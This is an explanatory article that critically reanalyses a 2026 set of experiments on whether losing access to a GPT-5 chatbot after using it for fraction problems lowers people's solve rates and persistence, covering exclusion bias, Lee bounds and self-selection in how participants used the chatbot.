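# Does ten minutes of AI help reduce people's motivation? The 2026 persistence experiments and the debate about AI and laziness

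## What the study asked and the ideas behind it

In April 2026, Liu, Christian and three colleagues published *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They reported that people who had solved problems with an AI chatbot, and then lost it, got fewer of the next problems right than people who had never had one. In two of their three experiments, the people who lost the chatbot also skipped significantly more problems. The researchers took the skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to keep trying, and in October news outlets reported that interpretation as a story about motivation.

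Grace Liu, the first author, is a doctoral student in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The co-authors are Brian Christian, of the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley; Tsvetomira Dumbalska, also of Oxford; Michiel Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Rachit Dubey, of the University of California, Los Angeles. They posted the paper as a preprint, before peer review, on 6 April 2026. They revised it in October and presented it that month at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco.

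The team recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The analyses cover the 1,060 who remained after the team excluded anyone who failed an attention check or fell below a minimum standard of skill. Two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. In all three, one group, the AI condition, worked through a first set of problems (the learning phase) with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar, then lost access to it for the last three problems (the test phase). The control condition never had a chatbot.

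A whole session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues say on their project page that the part with the AI took roughly ten minutes, which is the figure in headlines such as Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*.

### The mentor and the chatbot

The paper opens with a student who keeps asking a mentor to solve coding problems. The mentor walks through the solutions at first, but a good mentor eventually notices that the student is learning to rely on help instead of learning to code. The mentor then stops and talks with the student about practice and sticking with hard things. Liu and colleagues argue that good collaborators look beyond the immediate task, varying the kind of help they give and sometimes giving none. Current chatbots answer almost any question immediately and refuse only on safety grounds, so Liu and colleagues asked what happens to people when that kind of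 help stops.

No experiment in the paper includes a mentor. Participants in the control condition worked alone, so the experiments compare having a chatbot with not having one. They can't rule out that a printed answer key, or a friend who gave away every answer, might have had the same effect. The chatbot was also an extreme case by design. For the fraction problems, the researchers gave it each question together with its solution, so a participant could type a single word and get the answer. They acknowledge this, and leave open whether a chatbot that asks guiding questions would do less harm.

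### Offloading and desirable difficulties

Participants in the AI condition were free to do what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it more exactly as using physical action to reduce what a task requires of the mind. Sam Gilbert's everyday example, in the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, is writing a shopping list so that you don't have to remember the items.

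Offloading often improves performance. In laboratory tasks, reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. But people tend to offload more than they need to, and *Get the unbalance right*, reviewing earlier work, reports that they offload more after experimenters have let them do it before. People also use a tool more when it becomes easier to use and rely more on their own memory when it becomes harder, as Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) explain in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*.

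A chatbot that can already see the problem is about as easy to use as a tool gets. Unlike a shopping list, it can also do the reasoning. The shopper still had to work out what the kitchen lacked, but someone who asks a chatbot for the answer to a fraction problem leaves the calculation to it.

To explain why that should matter a few minutes later, Liu told Live Science about "desirable difficulties", an idea from memory research that Liu described as "the productive struggle that builds skill over time". The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term in 1994 for effort that slows people down during practice but improves what they can do later. For example, closing a textbook and trying to recall the chapter is harder than rereading it and feels less successful, but a student who does this will usually remember more in the long run.

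The idea rests on a distinction between performance, which can be observed during practice, and learning, which shows up only later. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, illustrate it with a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, in which people practised three sequences of hand movements either one at a time or in a random order. The one-at-a-time group improved faster during practice. But when the researchers tested people ten days later with the sequences in random order, that group seemed to have learned almost nothing. Rohrer and Taylor made a similar comparison with people learning formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised the formulas mixed together solved 63 percent of new problems, against 20 percent for those who had practised them in blocks.

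Bjork and Bjork explain such results by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well it is connected to everything else a person knows. On their theory, the easier something is to retrieve during practice, the less the practice adds to its storage strength, so practice should add least when the answer is already on the screen. Anyone who looks up an answer they could have worked out gives up what Bjork and Bjork call "a powerful learning opportunity".

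The theory only partly fits the chatbot experiments. Difficulty helps only people who know enough to overcome it, so someone who has never learned to divide fractions gains little from struggling with a problem that requires it. The theory is also about what people retain after a delay, whereas Liu and colleagues tested their participants straight away. And it is mainly about memory. In a later article, *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) admit to having been "quite guilty of ignoring" motivation. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that people who let a chatbot do the practice will solve fewer problems without it, but no obvious reason to expect them to press "skip". To explain the skipping, Liu and colleagues add their own conjecture that people who keep getting instant answers come to expect them and miss out on the experience of working through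 something hard.

### Four things that reports run together

It helps to distinguish four things, because headlines about the study tend to treat performance, persistence and motivation as interchangeable.

Performance with AI is how many problems people get right while they can use the chatbot. It can be excellent even if they have learned nothing, since the chatbot may have done all the work. Unassisted performance is how well people do after they lose access to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues measure it by the solve rate, the share of test problems a participant answers correctly.

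Persistence means continuing to try at a difficult task. The study measured it by the skip rate, the share of problems a participant chose to skip by clicking a button. Motivation is the wish or reason behind the effort. Psychologists often study intrinsic motivation, which is wanting to do a task because the task itself is interesting, and they usually measure it by questionnaire.

Persistence and motivation often go together, but not always. Someone bored by fractions may finish all fifteen problems because they said they would, and someone who enjoys them may skip the last one because dinner is ready. Liu and colleagues recorded when people skipped problems but had to infer why. They argue that participants lost nothing by guessing wrong, because pay did not depend on correct answers and participants knew it. They therefore call skipping "a clear measure of motivation and persistence,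 independent of ability". The paper describes no questionnaire about how motivated people felt, so every headline about motivation depends on this inference.

In the study, a skipped problem counts as a wrong answer, so the solve rate and the skip rate overlap. Someone who skips one of the three test problems can score at most two-thirds, however good they are at fractions. If the solve rate is lower in the AI condition than in the control condition, some of the gap may come from people who tried a problem and got it wrong, and some from people who didn't try.

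### What earlier evidence lacked

People were worrying about AI and human skill well before 2026, but Liu and colleagues objected that most of the existing evidence was correlational and that much of the rest came from small samples. In a correlational study, researchers check whether two things go together in people whose circumstances they did not control. If they found that heavy chatbot users give up easily, they could not tell from that alone whether chatbots had made them that way or whether people who give up easily are more likely to use chatbots heavily.

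Liu and colleagues include in this class Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies and Michael Gerlich's survey on AI and critical thinking. They cite Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues' essay-writing study and Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's study on learning new skills as examples of studies with small samples.

The paper describes its experiments as "the first large-scale causal evidence" of the effect, which is a little generous. Its reference list includes a 2025 randomized trial by André Barcaui on ChatGPT and how much people remember, so there were already experiments on what remains after people stop using AI. Counting how often people give up seems to be the newer contribution.

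### How to read the results

The experiments used random assignment, which solves the problem with correlational studies. Their results come in three statistics that are easy to misread. An invented example illustrates all three.

Suppose researchers want to know whether coffee helps people spell. They recruit 200 volunteers, let a computer pick 100 at random to drink a cup, and give everyone a twenty-word spelling test. The coffee drinkers average 13.2 words right and the others 12.0. Because the computer chose at random, good spellers, tired people and coffee lovers were all equally likely to land in either group. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in whether they drank the coffee. The comparison becomes less reliable if the researchers later drop people for a reason that coffee could have affected, such as getting fewer than five words right. Coffee might have helped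 a few weak spellers reach five, so they would stay in the coffee group while similar people were dropped from the other.

Whether a gap of 1.2 words is large depends on how much people's scores differ anyway. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If that spread is 4 words, d is 1.2 divided by 4, or 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With a d of 0.3 and bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen coffee drinker would outscore a randomly chosen non-drinker about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A minus sign in front of d shows only which group scored lower. The raw percentages are also useful in the chatbot experiments, because with three test problems a participant's solve rate can only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, which spreads individual scores widely and so lowers d.

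Another 200 volunteers would have given a slightly different gap. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is because of this variation. In the coffee study it runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 words, and effects inside that range fit the data better than effects outside it. The "95%" means that if researchers used the method many times, and its assumptions held each time, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true effect. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies in this particular interval.

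The P value is calculated by assuming that coffee makes no difference at all. If that were true, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.2 words about 3.5 times in 100, so P is 0.035. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when P is 0.05 or less. A P value of 0.035 does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that coffee does nothing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation already assumes no effect, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same misreadings among students, doctors, researchers and people who teach statistics.

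If the coffee study were run again with half as many people, 50 in each group, and gave the same averages and spread, the gap would still be 1.2 words and d would still be 0.3. But P would now be about 0.14, and the interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 2.8. The result would be "not significant", and a careless writer would report that coffee had no effect, which Greenland and colleagues list among the common mistakes. The smaller study has too few people to distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of two words, since its results fit both about equally well.

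## The first experiment: fraction problems with a chatbot that is then removed

Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people for their first experiment and randomly assigned 191 to the AI condition and 163 to the control condition. They paid each person $2.60, whatever their score, for about 13 minutes of work, or roughly $12 an hour.

The researchers told all participants that the study was about how different "learning interventions" affect learning. They told the control group to work through a set of fraction problems on their own, without AI tools or Google. They told the AI group that they would have ChatGPT and should try to use it for help, but that it wouldn't be available for some problems. The paper describes the later removal of ChatGPT as coming "without warning", which is right about the timing, since participants knew they would face some problems alone but not which ones.

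### The fifteen problems

The learning phase had twelve problems in a fixed order: four that take one step, four that take two, and four that take three. The fourth problem, for example, was 3/4 ÷ 2/3. To divide by a fraction, you flip it and multiply, so this becomes 3/4 × 3/2, which is 9/8.

The eleventh problem is ((2/3 + 1/4) × 6/7) ÷ 3/5, and it goes like this:

1. Add the fractions in the inner brackets by giving them a common denominator: 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12.
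2. Multiply by 6/7: 11/12 × 6/7 = 66/84, which simplifies to 11/14.
3. Divide by 3/5, which means multiplying by 5/3: 11/14 × 5/3 = 55/42, or 1 13/42.

Each step is school arithmetic, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. Someone who has forgotten how to find a common denominator can't get past the first step. Participants had to type their answers as fractions or mixed numbers, not decimals, which made a calculator less useful.

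In the AI condition, a chat window beside each problem displayed a greeting that told participants the chatbot could already see the problem. GPT-5 also had the solution, so a participant could ask for an explanation of common denominators or type "answer?" and copy the reply. Someone who copied the answer twelve times would finish the learning phase with a nearly perfect score without having practiced.

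In both conditions, every problem had a "skip" button, and anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution on the same screen. So people in the control condition got some help when they made mistakes. People who copied correct answers from the chatbot didn't see these solutions, though they could have asked it for a worked solution.

After the twelfth problem the chat window disappeared, and everyone got the same three test problems:

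- (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which equals 11/20
- (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), which equals 11/48
- 3/4 ÷ 1/2, which equals 3/2

The test problems have the same mix of difficulty as the learning phase, with one two-step, one three-step and one single-step problem. They also overlap with it a good deal. The first test problem is identical to the fifth learning problem. The second reuses 2/3 + 1/4, which had come up twice, and 3/4 − 1/2, which had come up once.

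This overlap makes a gap between the conditions harder to interpret. Before the test, people in the control condition had tried some of the same sums and had seen the solution to any they got wrong. People in the AI condition had seen those sums on the screen but may never have worked them out. If the control condition does better, practice may have made those people better at fractions, without the chatbot having made anyone worse. The experiment didn't measure participants' ability beforehand, so it can't show whether practice helped one group or the chatbot harmed the other. Liu and colleagues come close to the practice explanation when they write that, at a minimum, AI assistance takes away the practice through which people build lasting skill. That claim is less alarming than the one in the headlines, but it still matters for students.

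### What happened at the test

People in the AI condition solved more of the learning problems than people in the control condition, and skipped fewer, while they had the chatbot. On the test, without it, they solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. The first and last rows of this table are the paper's averages, and the middle row is 1 minus their sum.

| Share of the three test problems | AI condition | Control condition |
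|---|---|---|
| Correct (solve rate) | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Attempted but wrong | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Skipped (skip rate) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The solve rates differ by 0.16, or about half a problem out of three. Cohen's d is −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.19, P < 0.001), which by the usual convention is slightly smaller than a medium effect.

The skip rates differ by 0.09, or roughly one extra skipped problem for every four people (d = 0.25, interval 0.02 to 0.48, P = 0.031). This evidence is noticeably weaker than the evidence for the solve rate, because the interval runs from a negligible effect to a medium one. Most people in both conditions skipped nothing. In the AI condition, an average of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.36 is only possible if at least 70 percent of people attempted all three problems, so the difference in skip rates comes from a minority.

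Skipped problems count as wrong, so the 0.16 gap in solve rates includes both skipping and wrong answers. If the table's figures are taken at face value, 0.09 of the gap came from more skipping by people who lost the chatbot, and 0.07 from more wrong answers. Among the problems people attempted, the AI condition got about 71 percent right and the control condition about 82 percent. Skipping a problem may or may not be a sign of low motivation.

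### Whom the researchers left out

One reason not to take the numbers at face value is that they cover only 307 of the 354 participants. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a simple attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve learning problems. The second rule was meant to ensure that everyone in the analysis could do basic fractions. Three correct answers seemed a low bar, since the learning phase began with one-step problems.

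The cutoff was easy to meet only in the AI condition. Someone in the control condition who has forgotten how fractions work might get two of the twelve problems right, and the researchers would drop that person from the data. Someone in the AI condition who has forgotten just as much could type "answer?" three times, copy the replies and stay in. Both would do badly on the test, but only the second person's score would lower their group's average. This is the same problem as with the excluded spellers in the coffee experiment, except that a chatbot with the solutions helps a weak participant far more than coffee could.

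This probably happened a lot. The researchers excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI condition (3 percent) and 41 of the 163 in the control condition (25 percent). If the rules had affected both conditions equally, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million experiments. The attention check can't explain much of the difference. At most 6 people in the AI condition failed it, and the same failure rate in the control condition would account for about 5 of the 41 exclusions. Most of the rest must have failed the three-problem rule.

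The rule could also have distorted the skip rate in the same direction. Anyone in the control condition who skipped ten of the twelve learning problems was certain to fail the rule, however good they were at fractions. Bored or impatient people are the most likely to skip that many, and also the most likely to skip test problems. Equally bored people in the AI condition could get through more easily by pasting in the chatbot's answers. The rule may therefore have removed some of the least persistent people from the control condition while leaving similar people in the AI condition.

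Liu and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, which is that the AI condition may have kept more people of low ability, and that this could have inflated the performance gap. This mistake is common and easy to make. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, examined experimental articles in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. Almost 47 percent of the articles selected or adjusted their data using something measured after the treatment had begun. They explain that the resulting bias can go in any direction and be of any size.

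The What Works Clearinghouse's *Standards Handbook, Version 4.0* (2017), a draft guide from the body that rates education studies for the US Department of Education, classes a randomized trial as "compromised" if researchers exclude people based on a measure that the treatment may have affected. How well people solve problems with a chatbot's help is clearly such a measure.

The handbook also has a more lenient standard for participants who go missing for other reasons. This study lost 13 percent of its participants overall, and the loss rates in the two groups differed by 22 percentage points. For that overall loss, the standard allows a difference of about 6 points under cautious assumptions or about 11 under optimistic ones.

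### A worst case

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much the unequal exclusions could have biased the result, called Lee bounds after a 2009 article by the economist David Lee. The analyst removes people from the group that kept a larger share of its participants until both groups have kept the same share. Nobody knows which people to remove, so the analyst does this twice, first removing the lowest scorers and then the highest. The true effect should lie between the two results, apart from chance variation.

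Researchers use the method for much smaller imbalances than this one. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which one condition kept about 90 percent of its participants and the others 98 percent or more. Liu and colleagues don't report such bounds for their first experiment, but they can be roughly calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The rough calculation that follows is not a result from their paper.

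In the control condition, 122 of 163 people remained, or 75 percent, compared with 185 of 191 in the AI condition. Keeping 75 percent of the AI condition would leave 143 people, so the trimming has to remove 42 of the 185, about 23 percent. In the worst case for the study's conclusion, those 42 scored lowest on the test.

Between 20 and 31 percent of the AI condition, or roughly 36 to 58 people, solved none of the three test problems. This range follows from the condition's mean solve rate of 0.57 and standard deviation of 0.41. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of people who solved none, one, two and all three problems. The shares must add up to 1 and match that mean and standard deviation. These three constraints don't determine all four shares, but they imply that p₀ = 0.65 − p₃. Since no share can be negative, p₃ must lie between about 0.34 and 0.45, which gives the range for p₀. The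 same reasoning gives between 2 and 15 percent for the control condition.

If at least 42 people scored zero, removing 42 of them doesn't change the total score. The 185 people's scores add up to 185 × 0.57, or about 105, which gives the remaining 143 people an average of 0.74. If only 36 people scored zero, the other six removed would each have solved one problem, and the remaining average would be 0.72. The control condition's average is 0.73, so in the worst case the gap disappears.

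In the worst case for the skip rate, removing the 42 people who skipped the most would leave the AI condition with a rate of roughly 0.03, well below the control condition's 0.11. That would reverse the study's finding, because the people who had used the chatbot would have given up less often than the control group.

The opposite extreme, removing the 42 highest scorers, would lower the AI condition's solve rate to 0.44 and widen the gap to 0.29. That seems unlikely to be right, since the rule was supposed to remove people who were bad at fractions. But the published averages alone are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

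Trimming this much doesn't always erase a result. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, had to trim almost 24 percent of one group for one task. The estimated effect of −4.96 became a range from −7.01 to −3.34, which is entirely negative. On a second task, with 29 percent trimmed, the range was −1.58 to 1.90, which includes zero. The first fraction experiment looks more like the second task.

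### How seriously to take it

The worst case rests on two assumptions. The much safer one is that having the chatbot could only help people pass the three-problem rule. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), a technical paper on the method, gives the general requirement that anyone who would stay in the sample without the treatment would also stay in with it. That seems reasonable here, because someone who can solve three fraction problems alone can presumably solve three with the answers available. Under this assumption, the bounds describe the effect on people who would have passed the rule with or without the chatbot, which is the group the researchers wanted to study.

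The other assumption makes this a worst case because it requires the people who passed only because of the chatbot to be exactly the people with the lowest test scores. In real data, the two groups would not match exactly. Someone who is weak at fractions might still remember how to do 3/4 ÷ 1/2, and someone who is good at them might skip all three test problems because they want the session to end. Every such exception would leave some of the gap in place.

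Putting the excluded people back into both groups, instead of removing people from the AI condition, gives a better sense of what is likely. Random assignment made the original groups of 191 and 163 comparable, apart from chance, and comparing everyone would restore that. The published results don't include the excluded people's test scores, but we can calculate what various guesses about them would imply.

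| Assumed average test score of excluded people | AI condition, all 191 | Control condition, all 163 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | none |
| 1/6 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The second row deserves the most attention because anyone who failed the three-problem rule had solved at most two of the twelve learning problems, or one-sixth. The test had the same mix of difficulty, so a score of about one-sixth there would be unsurprising, though people might have done somewhat better after seeing so many corrected solutions. If they had scored about one-sixth, the gap would shrink from 0.16 to 0.03. That is too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size, because the confidence interval would extend about 0.08 in each direction.

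This comparison also has a weakness, because its averages include people who can't do fractions and would fail the test whatever happened earlier. Including them dilutes any effect on the others, but only modestly. If a quarter of participants couldn't do fractions, an overall gap of 0.03 would correspond to a gap of about 0.04 among the rest.

Even so, the chatbot probably had some effect on test results, because people who copy twelve answers miss twelve chances to practise, and the test repeats one of the problems exactly. But the published difference of 0.16 is probably too large, and we can't tell from the first experiment alone how much of it is real. The skip rate result is less reliable, because the evidence for it was weaker to begin with and the exclusion rule may have removed people for skipping.

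The experiment needed a measure of skill from before the chatbot appeared. If everyone first attempts a few easy problems unaided, researchers can exclude those who fail them before the chatbot can affect who stays. The What Works Clearinghouse has a similar requirement for compromised trials, which can earn at most its second-highest rating, and only if the researchers show that the groups they analysed were alike at the start. Liu and colleagues had no such measure for these 354 people, so they recruited 667 others and began with a pretest.

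## The second experiment: a larger repeat, and the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints

The pretest had three one-step problems: 3/5 + 1/4, 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/2 ÷ 1/4. Everyone worked on them without help and saw the solution after each one. Liu and colleagues then excluded anyone who solved none of them or failed an attention check (a survey question that told people to choose 10 on a ten-point scale).

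The researchers had assigned everyone to a condition at random, but participants didn't find out which one until they had finished the pretest, so nobody could use the chatbot to pass it. That fixed the unequal exclusions of the first experiment. The exclusion rules removed 41 people from each condition (11.7 percent of the 349 in the AI condition and 12.9 percent of the 318 in the control condition), leaving 308 people with the chatbot and 277 without it.

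In the repeat, the researchers also gave the control condition a sidebar. In the first experiment only the AI condition had one, so only those participants saw part of the screen vanish just before the test, which might have distracted or annoyed them regardless of what the sidebar contained. The control condition's sidebar was headed "How to Solve Fractions" and showed worked solutions to the three pretest problems, with a short rule for each kind of problem. It also disappeared before the test.

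Otherwise the repeat stayed close to the original. The learning phase had eleven problems of one to three steps, and the test used the same three problems as before. The first test problem had again appeared in the learning phase, so a lower score in the AI condition could still reflect only missed practice.

### What else differed between the conditions

As Liu and colleagues argue, the panel gave the control condition no new information, because everyone had seen those solutions during the pretest. But it kept the solutions available for eleven problems, so someone who had forgotten how to divide fractions could look up the rule and practise it several times before the test. People in the AI condition could get the same explanation from the chatbot only if they thought to ask for it.

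The instructions also differed between conditions. The researchers "highly encourage[d]" participants in the control condition to use paper and pen and to take their time. They didn't give this advice to participants in the AI condition, who were told to use the chatbot however they liked, including for "hints, answers, or solutions". The first experiment's instructions hadn't mentioned paper or taking time. People who follow that advice will probably make fewer mistakes, and may skip less, regardless of how the chatbot affects the other group.

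Neither difference looks big enough to explain the whole result. But both would tend to raise the control condition's scores, so they might have contributed to the gap, which was small.

### The results for everyone

The AI group again did better than the control group during the learning phase and worse on the test. After losing the chatbot, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems on average, compared with 77% for the control group (d = −0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03, P = 0.020). The control group therefore solved about one extra problem for every five or six people. The difference is statistically significant but small by the usual convention.

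The gap of 0.06 is also less than half the first experiment's gap of 0.16. It shrank mostly because the AI condition's solve rate rose from 0.57 to 0.71, while the control condition's rose only from 0.73 to 0.77. We would expect this if the first experiment had kept people in the AI condition who couldn't do fractions. The first experiment would also have shown a gap of about 0.06 if the people it excluded had stayed in and solved somewhat under a third of the test problems. Chance may explain some of the change too, since a rough calculation gives a P value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two experiments' gaps.

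The skip rates were 0.10 in the AI condition and 0.07 in the control condition, or roughly one extra skipped problem for every dozen people. The difference was not significant (d = 0.10, interval −0.07 to 0.26, P = 0.239). This experiment was the largest of the three and was designed to fix the flaws of the first, but it did not establish that people give up more often after losing access to a chatbot.

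The result doesn't rule out an effect on persistence either. The confidence interval includes zero and just reaches the first experiment's estimate of d = 0.25. If the true effect were that large, an experiment with 585 people would produce a significant result about 85% of the time, so the lack of one is some evidence that the first experiment overestimated the effect. But if the true effect were only 0.10, the same experiment would miss it more than 75% of the time, so a small effect remains quite possible.

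The headlines gave little sign of this. On their project page, Liu and colleagues write that they "replicated the core effects", but their text gives only the solve rates for this experiment, and the skip rates appear only in a chart. The technology news site The Decoder was more careful, reporting in *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* that skip rates were "roughly even on average".

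The gap in solve rates also appeared when Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems. In this group, participants in the AI condition solved 0.78 of the test problems, and those in the control condition solved 0.85 (P = 0.03). Participants had qualified for the group before they knew their condition, so the comparison keeps the advantage of random assignment. The result suggests that the gap isn't limited to people who were already weak at fractions. Skip rates were again close, at 0.07 and 0.05 (P = 0.47).

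The counts for this check don't quite add up. The appendix lists 207 of 349 people excluded from the AI condition and 173 of 318 from the control condition, which would leave 142 and 145, but it reports 143 and 140. An error this small probably makes little difference to the averages.

### Answers, hints and people who ignored the chatbot

Liu and colleagues suggest that skip rates differed depending on how people used the chatbot, which the overall rates don't show. At the end of the experiment, they gave the AI condition a multiple-choice question about how they had used it. Most people, 61 percent, said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, while 27 percent said they had used it for hints or clarifications and 12 percent said they hadn't used it.

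| Reported use | People | Test solve rate | Change in solve rate since pretest | Test skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 0.76 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| No use | 37 | 0.89 | +0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control condition | 277 | 0.77 | +0.01 | 0.07 |

People who asked for answers solved significantly fewer test problems than every other group. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. The "change" column compares each group's test results with its own pretest results. It doesn't measure skill gained or lost, because two of the three test problems took more than one step, while all the pretest problems took only one.

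Skipping followed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. People who asked for answers skipped more on the test than the control condition (P = 0.033) and more than people who asked for hints (P = 0.019). Their skip rate also rose more between pretest and test, by 0.11 against 0.06 in the control condition, but that difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). Making several comparisons raises the odds that at least one P value will fall below 0.05 by chance, so researchers often set a stricter threshold, commonly 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. Comparing the people who asked for answers with each of the other three groups would then require a P below about 0.017, and neither difference in test skip rates meets that. The difference in solve rates between people who asked for answers and the control condition easily does (P < 0.001).

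Many readers concluded from these figures that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. Jude Cramer drew the same lesson in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (2026), a Fast Company article that Carnegie Mellon reprinted, and concluded that the harm comes from relying on AI totally. Liu and colleagues warn in their paper that the findings about types of use are "not necessarily causal". A page later, though, they write that the same findings show how "reliance on AI negatively impacts persistence and independent performance", and their project page repeats the claim about hints without the warning.

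### Why the split does not show cause and effect

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned who got a chatbot, but participants chose what to ask it. A person who finds fractions tedious is probably more likely to ask for answers and to skip a problem later, even if the chatbot has no effect.

A fair comparison would be between the 189 people who asked for answers and the people in the control condition who would have done the same if given a chatbot. Nobody knows who those people are, so the researchers had to compare the 189 with the whole control condition, which also includes people who would have asked for hints or ignored the chatbot.

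Other studies share this problem. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes the kind of help researchers assign from the share of the thinking people then do themselves. Fan groups the persistence paper with several others that randomized access to AI but only observed how people used it, and concludes that selection "cannot be excluded" in such studies, meaning that stronger or more motivated people may choose better ways of using AI.

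The 37 people who ignored the chatbot are the best evidence that something like this happened. They solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control condition. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. Both groups had worked on their own, and the people who ignored the chatbot didn't have the control condition's panel of worked examples. People who turn down a chatbot's answers probably tend to be more capable or more conscientious than average, since a chatbot they never used is unlikely to have made them better at fractions.

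In another trial, however, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), students who had access to GPT but didn't use it scored close to the control group on a later exam. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which had only 37 such people.

### What the pretest can and cannot rule out

In their defence, Liu and colleagues argue that participants began with similar skill and motivation. They base this on the pretest, where the three types of user and the control group did not differ significantly in solve rates (P = 0.306) or skip rates (P = 0.639).

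The pretest scores give this defence some support. Subtracting each group's change from its test score gives pretest solve rates of about 0.75 for people who asked for answers, 0.71 for people who asked for hints, 0.78 for people who ignored the chatbot and 0.76 for the control condition. The people who asked for hints had the lowest average, so it is hard to argue that they did well later just because they were better at fractions.

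But three easy problems can't measure skill very precisely. After the researchers excluded people who solved none, the only possible scores were one-third, two-thirds and 1. Two people with full marks might still differ a great deal in their ability to solve a problem like (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), which takes three steps.

The pretest is an even weaker measure of persistence. The same subtraction suggests that people in the control condition, and those who asked for answers or hints, skipped only 1 or 2 percent of the pretest problems. Hardly anyone gives up on 1/2 ÷ 1/4 in the first minute of a paid task. Someone who would quit after a dozen harder problems looks the same at that point as someone who would finish, so similar skip rates on the pretest can't show that the groups were equally motivated.

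The people who ignored the chatbot show how much the pretest may have missed. Their solve rate rose by 0.11 between pretest and test, compared with 0.01 in the control condition, a difference of 0.10 even though neither group had used AI. The difference between people who asked for answers and the control condition, which Liu and colleagues attribute to reliance on AI, is similar, at 0.11. The statistical evidence for it is much stronger because it involves 189 people instead of 37. But a low P value is evidence only against chance, and doesn't rule out that different kinds of people chose to use the chatbot differently.

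### Can people report how they used a chatbot?

The split also depends on what people remembered, and were willing to admit, after the test. Liu and colleagues checked the chat records of the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI, and found that 31 had sent no messages. They don't describe a similar check for the people who said they had asked for hints.

People are more likely to blur that distinction. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared students' own accounts with their chat records in a trial at Middlebury College in Vermont. Of the students who were allowed to use AI, 17 percent reported using it to draft text, but the records showed that 29 percent did. They also under-reported editing, with 14 percent reporting it and 23 percent doing it according to the records.

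If people in the fraction experiment were similarly reluctant to admit copying, some of those who reported asking for hints had actually copied answers. The true difference between hints and answers would then be larger than the table shows, assuming the copying did harm. But self-reports could also make copying look worse than it was, because a person who has just struggled through three test problems may be more inclined to think "I only copied the answers" than a person who found them easy. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* avoids this problem because its researchers read the chats themselves. For each chat, they noted whether the student had tried the problem first, what the student asked for, and how the student changed the answer afterwards.

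Even if we trust the reports, the hints group was too small to show that hints are harmless. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between those 82 people and the control condition runs from 0.09 lower to 0.07 higher. The finding of "no significant impairment" is therefore compatible with an impairment larger than the 0.06 gap Liu and colleagues found between the two full conditions.

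### An estimate for the people who used the chatbot

There is a way to estimate the effect on people who actually used the chatbot without giving up the benefit of random assignment. It starts from the difference between the two whole conditions, which was 0.06. Suppose that having access to the chatbot made no difference to the 12 percent who never used it. The whole gap must then come from the 88 percent who did:

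0.88 × (effect among users) = 0.06

effect among users = 0.06 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.07

By this estimate, using the chatbot lowered people's solve rate by about 0.07, or one fewer test problem solved for every five people. Scaling up the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.14.

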